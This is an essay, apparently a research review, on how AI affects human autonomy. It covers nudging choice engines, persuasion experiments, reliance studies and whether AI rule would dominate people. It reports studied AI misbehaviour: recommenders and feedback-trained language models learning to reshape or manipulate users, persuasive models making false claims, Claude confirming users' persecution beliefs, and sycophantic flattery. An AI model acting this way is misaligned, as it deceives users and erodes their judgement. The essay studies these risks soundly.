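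Choice engines could also differ in how strongly they steer people. A mild one would list suitable pension plans, a stronger one would require extra clicks to choose a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it recommended. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, with legal safeguards against manipulative engines. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines are compatible with the liberalism of Mill and Hayek because people could still choose for themselves.

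Koralus replies that personalised nudges are harder to see and contest. Everyone in a shop can see a printed warning and argue about whether it should be there. If a warning appears on one shopper's screen but not on her neighbour's, they have no shared experience to discuss. A general notice that the system may contain nudges would help them little, much like a cookie banner. Personalisation therefore conflicts with Sunstein's own demand for transparency. An auditor with access to the engine's records could partly address this by comparing thousands of screens, but the public would then depend on the auditor to notice problems.

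Koralus also argues that central guidance stops people learning from their own choices. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension linked to their salary and had few decisions to make, so it was sensible to accept whatever the employer offered. After governments and employers changed the system, people had to plan, and the habit of accepting what was offered served them badly. Default plans now usually put savings into index funds, which track the market. If index funds became a bad choice too, people who had never considered anything else would be slow to notice.

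Society would also learn less, much as it would without Mill's experiments in living. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things. With one central engine, people would have fewer chances to discover that its model of the world was wrong.

Steering by AI is a more serious problem when a single AI system influences more of a person's decisions. Koralus's argument is much stronger against a system that determines which jobs, homes, news and treatments people consider than against a pension default, which affects only one decision.

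The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, McCord's reply to *Liberal AI*, raises a different difficulty. A choice engine is supposed to steer a woman towards what she would choose if she were well informed and unbiased, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. If she spends her savings on travel at 25, she may be neglecting her future, or she may have carefully concluded that people should travel while they are young. An engine that treats the trip as a mistake relies on a judgement about what is good for her, even if it lets her buy the ticket.

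### Judgements that survive questions

Koralus thinks people can be influenced from outside without losing autonomy. If a woman sees rain through the window and changes her mind about the weather, something outside her caused the change, but the new belief is still her own. Koralus's test is whether an influence helps people reach "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if she would still accept it, by her own standards, whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. If a question helps her reach such a judgement, it doesn't matter whether the question came from her, a friend or a machine.

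Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who is choosing from a food-delivery app's almost endless menu. Left alone, she orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. If she stopped to think about nutrition and delivery times, she would probably order the same meal, so her quick choice is in equilibrium. Now suppose the app displays a big sign showing what is most popular in her area. She worries about missing out and orders that instead.

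The sign is true and removes no option, and the designer may have meant it kindly, since popularity is some guide to quality. But fear of missing out isn't a reason she would stand by if she thought about it, so the sign interfered with her autonomy even though it left her free to choose. Her original order was autonomous although she had hardly deliberated, which is a useful result because people have to make most small choices quickly.

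The test is harder to apply when people disagree about which questions are appropriate, and Koralus admits that there is no final answer. A scientist needn't rule out an evil demon who falsifies her measurements. A guest enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether even lovelier friends are dining elsewhere, although she might prefer their table if she knew about it. Koralus relies on communities of truth-seekers to work out which questions matter, but communities differ. The elders who expel girls for seeking an education might ask whether a girl is honouring her parents but never what she would like to study. Whoever chooses the questions has much the same power as the designer who decides what counts as a bias.

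The app records what the hungry customer ordered, but not what she would have thought on reflection. Its designers could follow Prunkl's advice and ask a sample of customers the next day whether they stood by their choices, but the answers might depend on the question's wording or on how good the meal was. Some people also change their minds each time they reconsider a difficult choice, so they may have no stable judgement for the app to protect.

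A judgement might also survive every question only because earlier influences shaped the standards the person uses to answer. Christman's test of authenticity deals with this more directly because, as Rubel and colleagues explain, it requires people to reflect on how they acquired their values. Koralus could add questions about this to the appropriate range of questions. Without them, a system that changed people's desires thoroughly enough could pass Koralus's test.

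### When changing tastes pays

A recommender system can get more of its suggestions accepted by changing what people want. Suppose a user with varied tastes accepts 50 of the 100 videos that one system suggests. A second system uses its first 10 suggestions to push one narrow kind of video. She accepts only 3 of these, but her tastes narrow, and she then accepts 80 per cent of the next 90, or 72 videos. The second system gets 75 acceptances, 50 per cent more than the first.

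The second system overtakes the first in the seventeenth round. If its developers had trained it to maximise acceptances over months, it could have found this strategy by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Training it only to get the next suggestion accepted would not have rewarded taking the early losses.

When an AI system changes what its users want, researchers call it induced preference change. They have mostly studied it in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2023) found that a simple learning program made early recommendations that left simulated users more polarised, so that they would accept later ones more reliably. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) found that training for long-term engagement could produce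 systems that shifted simulated users' preferences. The researchers reduced the shifts by penalising changes that safer recommendations wouldn't have caused.

Assistants can learn something similar from users' ratings. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation and to behave well towards the rest, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. These experiments show that training can produce such strategies, but they don't show how easily real people's preferences change, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

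Evidence from real users is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in their political attitudes. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. So a feed can have lasting effects on opinions and on what people choose to see, but the experiment doesn't show that X's system changed its users *because* this made them easier to please.

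Changing someone's tastes isn't wrong in itself. A good music teacher does it, and her pupils are usually grateful. But she helps them appreciate and compare more kinds of music, whereas the system in the example makes its user easier to predict by hiding alternatives. McCord describes where this could lead: "The Engine recommends what she wants and she wants what the Engine recommends." Asking the user whether she is satisfied would then not reveal the problem.

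### Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI assistant can also try to persuade people by argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

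People who talked to the average version of the AI moved 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Personalisation added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade them by exploiting what it knows about them. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Later adjustments to a model could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from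 about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

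The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because explicitly telling one model to invent facts did not increase its persuasiveness.

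In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of television and online advertisements tested in earlier elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points among voters who favoured the other side. About a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found remained more than a month later. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers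 had told all the models to stick to the facts.

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The researchers also coached 43 of them with a program that replayed their conversations and showed what the AI would have written. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

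| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Leading performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write short replies at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

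The AI also led people to give more money to charity. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people in a control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The effects mostly faded. Among participants who returned after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

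### Does persuasion by reasons harm autonomy?

If the nurse reads a dozen true and relevant facts about teaching and changes her plans, she has deliberated better than before, and it shouldn't matter that an AI found the facts. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave, and their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average. The effect lasted at least two months. The fact that the model persuaded people doesn't make this an attack on their autonomy.

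The 2026 experiments are less reassuring. Participants could hardly tell when the AI or a human was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. They still exercised judgement, but how well it served them depended on the writer's honesty. Ordinary political debate has the same weakness, since nobody checks most claims, but an AI can produce many more claims. It is encouraging that invented facts added no persuasive power, since a developer might make a model more accurate without making it much less convincing.

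The number of claims raises a further doubt, because few people could check 37 factual claims during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Some participants may have changed their minds because one of the claims answered their doubts, and others because the list was long. The researchers can't tell how often each happened. A long list is some evidence that a case is strong, but it's weak evidence when the writer has left out everything on the other side.

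By Koralus's test, a persuaded person's new opinion is her own if she would still hold it after considering the questions an opponent would ask. The model was instructed to argue one side, and its instructions didn't call for raising those questions. Forgetting may explain much of the fading in the model's effects, since people forget good arguments too, and the human persuaders' effects faded at least as completely. The fading therefore doesn't show that most of the new opinions failed the test.

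AI persuasion could also harm public deliberation even if it treats each person fairly. Human advocates disagree, and a voter who hears several of them learns the objections to each. A company whose assistant advises millions of people can decide which positions the assistant will argue for. Even if all the assistant's arguments were honest, everyone who relied on it would miss the same arguments for other positions.

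### From the laboratory to elections

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Science Media Centre Spain and Nature Asia (2025) note that results may differ in real campaigns. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot about taxes. The experiments show what AI can do once it has someone's attention, which is often the hardest thing for a campaign to get.

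Suppose one voter in fifty had such a conversation ten months before an election and remained 1.9 points closer to the campaign's position. The average shift across the electorate would be less than 0.04 points. If those same voters had the conversation the day before the vote and moved 12.9 points, the average shift would be about 0.26 points. Even that could matter only in a very close race, and a rival campaign's chatbot might cancel it out.

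The obstacle is smaller for general-purpose assistants, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversations themselves and keep returning, so repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade within months. An assistant with a slight political slant might gradually change its users' opinions, and they would have little reason to suspect it because they had only asked for help.

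## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

An AI assistant could weaken its users' judgement by doing their thinking for them, even if it never pushed a political view. Humboldt and Mill predicted that people who let the state or custom decide for them would become worse at deciding, and an assistant will answer far more questions than the state or custom does. But only some ways of relying on AI reduce autonomy.

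### Tasks, skills and values

If the nurse who might become a teacher asks an assistant how much pension she would lose by resigning, she has delegated a task. If she delegates all her calculations for ten years, she may also lose the skill of doing them herself. And if she asks whether security or satisfying work should matter more to her, and accepts the answer without thinking about it, she has handed over a value judgement.

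Asking the pension question doesn't reduce her autonomy, since she still decides what to do with the answer. Losing a skill often doesn't reduce it either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but, with GPS, still knows where she is and can go where she wants. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. A nurse who forgets long division has probably lost nothing of this kind, but if she forgets what a dangerous dose looks like, she can no longer tell when the software is wrong.

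Relying on AI for values is different from relying on GPS for directions, because a traveller using GPS still chooses where to go. If an assistant chooses the nurse's aims, she may pursue them competently without living by her own judgement.

An AI can misrepresent someone's values even when it is only doing a task for them. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the planning authority. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it, she has acted against her values, although she is as able as ever to write one herself. Asking for moral advice needn't mean giving up one's own judgement. If the nurse argues with what the assistant tells her about security, she is deliberating, much as she would with a friend.

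### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they did the study, which covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The definition concerns how someone manages within her circumstances, so a millionaire might be more disempowered than a prisoner.

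The condition about beliefs makes this broader than a loss of autonomy. For example, a nurse who carefully reads an out-of-date salary table forms a false belief while still using her own judgement.

Conversations rarely reveal what people truly value, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare it to a patient's relationship with her doctor. The doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness, so he could override her judgement even if he never does.

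To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations. One model discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic, if a user feared a rare disease because of common symptoms, and Claude pointed out that many conditions cause them and suggested seeing a doctor, the potential for distorted beliefs was "none". If Claude simply confirmed the diagnosis, it was "severe". The potential for distorted values was severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to the AI, and the potential for distorted actions was severe if she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

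More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. A "severe" rating from the model meets it even if the human chose "moderate". The rates of severe potential depend on that distinction, so they are rough estimates.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
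| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations that could badly distort someone's beliefs were rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, there would be about 76,000 of them in every 100 million conversations a day. The number of people affected is harder to estimate. If a user had 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance, she would have a 32 per cent chance of at least one such conversation that year. The true share of users affected is probably much lower, because Anthropic found that these patterns mostly involved people who repeatedly came back for guidance on emotional decisions.

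The risk also varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The figure was about 5 per cent for society and culture and for health, and below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations. People therefore seem to hand over the most judgement on subjects where their own values matter most.

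In one group of severe cases, Claude told users that technical glitches and coincidences proved that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for people, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to the responses. Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it.

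### How much of the potential became harm

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting taking advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people may regret a decision months later without telling the assistant, or never realise that they were misled.

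The study is good evidence that assistants sometimes encourage people to give up their judgement, but much weaker evidence about how often this harms them. It also has no comparison group. Without an assistant, some of these users might have consulted a horoscope or an angry friend and been worse off.

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the releases can't fully explain it because it continued gradually for months. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.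 Or the models may have made fewer plain mistakes, so that fewer people sent ratings to complain and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of regretting a value judgement or an action. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings, presumably because they still believed it.

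This matters because developers use people's approval to train assistants. In a further test with 360 invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so this kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

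### Trials of unaided performance

Randomised trials can test how well people perform once they no longer have the assistant, which records of conversations can't show. Most of these trials concern schoolwork or programming, so they provide more evidence about the loss of skills than about values.

Fan (2026) reviews this research in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In one of the largest trials, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 secondary-school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and had no detectable disadvantage in the exam.

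In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among people learning at work. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant about concepts scored at least 65 per cent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent.

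In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also tested whether people give up more easily after using AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked alone. Then they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which participants could skip.

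| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the damage. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying the assistant's answers, so more weak solvers remained in their group. The second experiment avoided this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The evidence on giving up is mixed, since the difference between the groups was significant in only two of the three experiments. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed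 at losing the assistant.

Much of the remaining gap may come from missed practice rather than damage to skills people already had. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked alone.

Other trials found no loss, or even a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays the second time, when nobody had AI. Most had used AI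 to explain things, and the few who had it write for them lost their advantage within the week.

Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 117 people that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. André Barcaui (2025), by contrast, gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people improved less at logic puzzles when AI help was cheap than when they had none, but the evidence was too weak to meet the usual standard. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), people used ChatGPT freely for eight sessions of puzzles and reading over four weeks, and their general mental ability did not change in the way some people fear.

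Together, the trials suggest that people learn less when AI does the thinking and may learn more when it explains. Fan warns that this interpretation is still unproven, because researchers assigned people to different tools but did not control how people used them. Students who ask for explanations might have learned more anyway.

### Critical thinking and habits of trust

Deciding what to do about a messy problem is closer to deliberation than adding fractions is. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents about a dispute in a contaminated town, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision, and could use an AI chatbot at the start, throughout, near the end or not at all.

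With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start scored 3.8 on average, against 2.8 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, they scored 4.5, against 5.8 for those who never had it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study found clear evidence that the chatbot's effect depended on the time available. People with 30 minutes and constant access also remembered significantly less of the documents than people without AI.

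The most encouraging result came from people who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot only near the end. They produced about as many arguments as people who worked alone, and their essays were less one-sided. This suggests that it helps to think first and consult the AI afterwards, but the experiment measured how well people did one task and didn't test whether their thinking later improved or declined.

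A large international group of experts reviewed the wider evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It describes a study of clinicians who had used AI for three months to help them find tumours. When they worked without it, their detection rate was about 6 percentage points lower than before they started using AI. This skill matters under the GPS test, because clinicians need it to notice what the AI misses. But the study was observational, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop.

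Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and ignore evidence against it. In an experiment where 2,784 people checked an AI's labels, they corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took more effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A separate study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. This is weak evidence that AI use harms critical thinking, since people who think less critically may use AI more.

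### Assistants that agree too readily

Many AI assistants flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also judged 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong every time, but the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

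To test whether this affects people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Their 2025 preprint describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read an account of someone else's quarrel and either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

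After talking to the flattering AI about their own quarrel, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. This may be partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person less often. Yet people rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

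The experiments compared two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether people would have been fairer to the other person without AI. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Even so, they show how an assistant can weaken someone's judgement by agreeing with it. Flattery makes people less likely to consider the questions their opinions must withstand to pass Koralus's test. A user who feels that the assistant respects her opinion may not notice that it has left out the other side.

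### The case for relying on AI

People can't think everything through, so handing over small matters can leave more attention for large ones. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, which may partly explain why they learned more. The argument depends on what people do with the time they save. If the nurse has an assistant draw up her budget, she might spend the extra hour thinking about her career or watching videos.

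People have also always relied on experts. A patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes usually can't check the research behind them, but she has used her judgement to decide whom to trust. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, but they point out that doctors have long training in ethics and a duty to respect what patients want. Doctors are also experts mainly on what a treatment will probably do, not on whether a particular patient should accept more pain to live longer. Similarly, an assistant's wide knowledge gives the nurse good reason to trust its pension figures, but much less reason to let it decide how much security should matter to her. A wise friend could still help her with that decision, often by asking her questions.

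Refusing help can leave someone unable to act, as Koralus warned. When people had only 10 minutes to decide about the contaminated town, those who had to start without AI tended to do worse. Help that only asks questions can fail too. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were almost three times as high when the AI told them what to fix as when it only prompted them to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment for people in an acute crisis.

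Some people prefer to let others decide, like the minority in the gambling experiment who paid to do so. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their study may reflect a lasting wish to defer. This preference is a fair defence of someone who knowingly hands over a decision and could take it back, but a much weaker one for the users in the study who told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves, or who asked it whether to eat or shower first. It is also unclear whether following an assistant's advice makes people better off. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but that doing so didn't improve their well-being.

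### The missing long-term studies

These studies measured only short-term effects. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after they had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes, and Barcaui's surprise test came after 45 days. Research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is also short-term. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three weeks, and earlier studies of this kind lasted three to five weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence on companions mixed, since some studies link heavy use to loneliness and others find that chatbots relieve it.

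*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using records from a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, and later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. But the records don't identify which students used AI, so they can't be used to measure its effect on any individual student.

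Fan proposes to fill this gap by randomly varying whether an assistant gives its users answers, hints or feedback and, with their permission, linking their conversations to regular tests they take without AI. That would show whether people lose skills over months or years. Value judgements would need a different kind of study. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision, such as whether to change careers, randomly give some of them an assistant, and ask everyone a year later whether they still stood by what they chose. None of the trials described above did this.

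Children are the hardest group to study. An adult who starts using an AI assistant at 40 has already had decades of practice making decisions, so trials with adults can't show what happens to someone who has used one since she was six. Researchers can hardly assign children at random to grow up with or without AI, so they will probably have to compare children whose families and schools made different choices about it, and who differ in many other ways too.

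## Would people still be free if an AI governed them well?

Suppose children grow up asking an AI assistant for help from the age of six, in a country where an AI also runs the government. It plans the hospitals, sets the taxes and allocates college places, all better than any human government has. It threatens nobody, and people get what they want. When a nurse begins to wonder about teaching, a place on a good course is already open to her, and she is delighted to take it.

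Suppose an AI governs a country well without coercing a resident, who is glad to live there. It hasn't manipulated her either, if she would be just as glad after learning how it arranged the country. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing. On a desire theory, she has lost something only if she wants a say in running her country, and many people don't. Aristotle would object that nobody in the country is a citizen, because he defined a citizen in the *Politics* as someone who shares in deliberating and judging on the city's behalf.

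One voter in an electorate of 30 million almost never changes the result, so a citizen of a democracy would lose hardly any influence of her own if an AI governed instead. But voters together can dismiss a democratic government, and it is unclear whether they could dismiss the AI.

### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of what is wrong with a power like this. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom is the absence of domination, and that people are dominated whenever someone could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does. On this view, a slave is unfree even if his master never beats him or gives him an order.

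In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit illustrates this with Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law allows him to forbid almost all of it. Pettit concludes that Nora isn't free, because she can do as she pleases only while Torvald is willing to let her.

Isaiah Berlin, who understood freedom as the absence of interference, accepted that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a good deal of it. Pettit replied that, on this view, Nora could make herself freer just by flattering Torvald until he stopped interfering, which seems an odd way to become free. Pettit's critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer can explain why it is odd without accepting his theory. If Nora has to flatter Torvald before she can go out, she has lost the option of going out without flattering him, and losing options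 is an ordinary loss of freedom.

The dispute is therefore about a master whom nobody has to please. Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than all his neighbours and could easily rule them, but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours are free because the giant is very unlikely to interfere. On Pettit's definition, they seem to live at the giant's mercy.

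A governing AI could resemble either Torvald or the giant. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei stressed his uncertainty but suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, likens such an AI to a parent and calls it close to a benevolent dictator. People would soon learn what the AI rewarded, much as Nora learned Torvald's moods. An AI that paid everyone the same income unconditionally would be more like the giant.

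Defenders of AI rule could reply that Torvald might change his mind, whereas developers could perhaps build an AI that never would. Such an AI would have no more discretion than a fixed law, so nobody would be subject to its will. This is a good reply if developers can build such an AI and prove that they have. But if its owners can retrain it, people still have human masters, whose goodwill they depend on. If nobody can retrain it, people depend on the developers having made no serious mistake.

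Even an AI that governed flawlessly and that nobody could misuse would leave people with no say in how they lived together. Pettit would call that domination, though Kramer would not. Pettit's view seems right about status, since adults reasonably resent it when someone manages their affairs without asking them, even if the results are good. It is harder to show that this loss outweighs a large gain in health or safety.

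### Can people take the power back?

Pettit thinks that interference dominates people only when they don't control it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for a drink that evening and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on his own instructions, and he can end the arrangement the next day. Similarly, a state can tax people without dominating them if they control the state.

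An AI whose authority people could revoke might therefore govern without being anyone's master. Some proposals for handing decisions to AI include a condition like this. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* imagines AIs that stay "corrigible", meaning some group of people or human process can still correct them, and that pass this property on to their successors. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs entrusted with a handover should keep to minimal and conservative goals, partly for legitimacy.

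It matters a great deal who the "group of people" is. If an AI obeys a company's board, the board can revoke the AI's authority, but everyone else is in Nora's position. Pettit also requires that people's control over their government not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. If the friend is much stronger than the man with the cupboard and could keep the key, he gets it back only because she is kind.

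The right to revoke the AI's authority can also lose value without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose the AI's government is worth 100 units a year to people, and human officials could provide 80. Anyone who misuses the AI has to keep its service above 80, or people would gain by dismissing it. Now suppose no human runs a hospital or a power grid for thirty years, and by then human officials could provide only 30. The service could fall to 31 and people would still lose by dismissing the AI. They would have the same legal right as before, but it would protect them much less.

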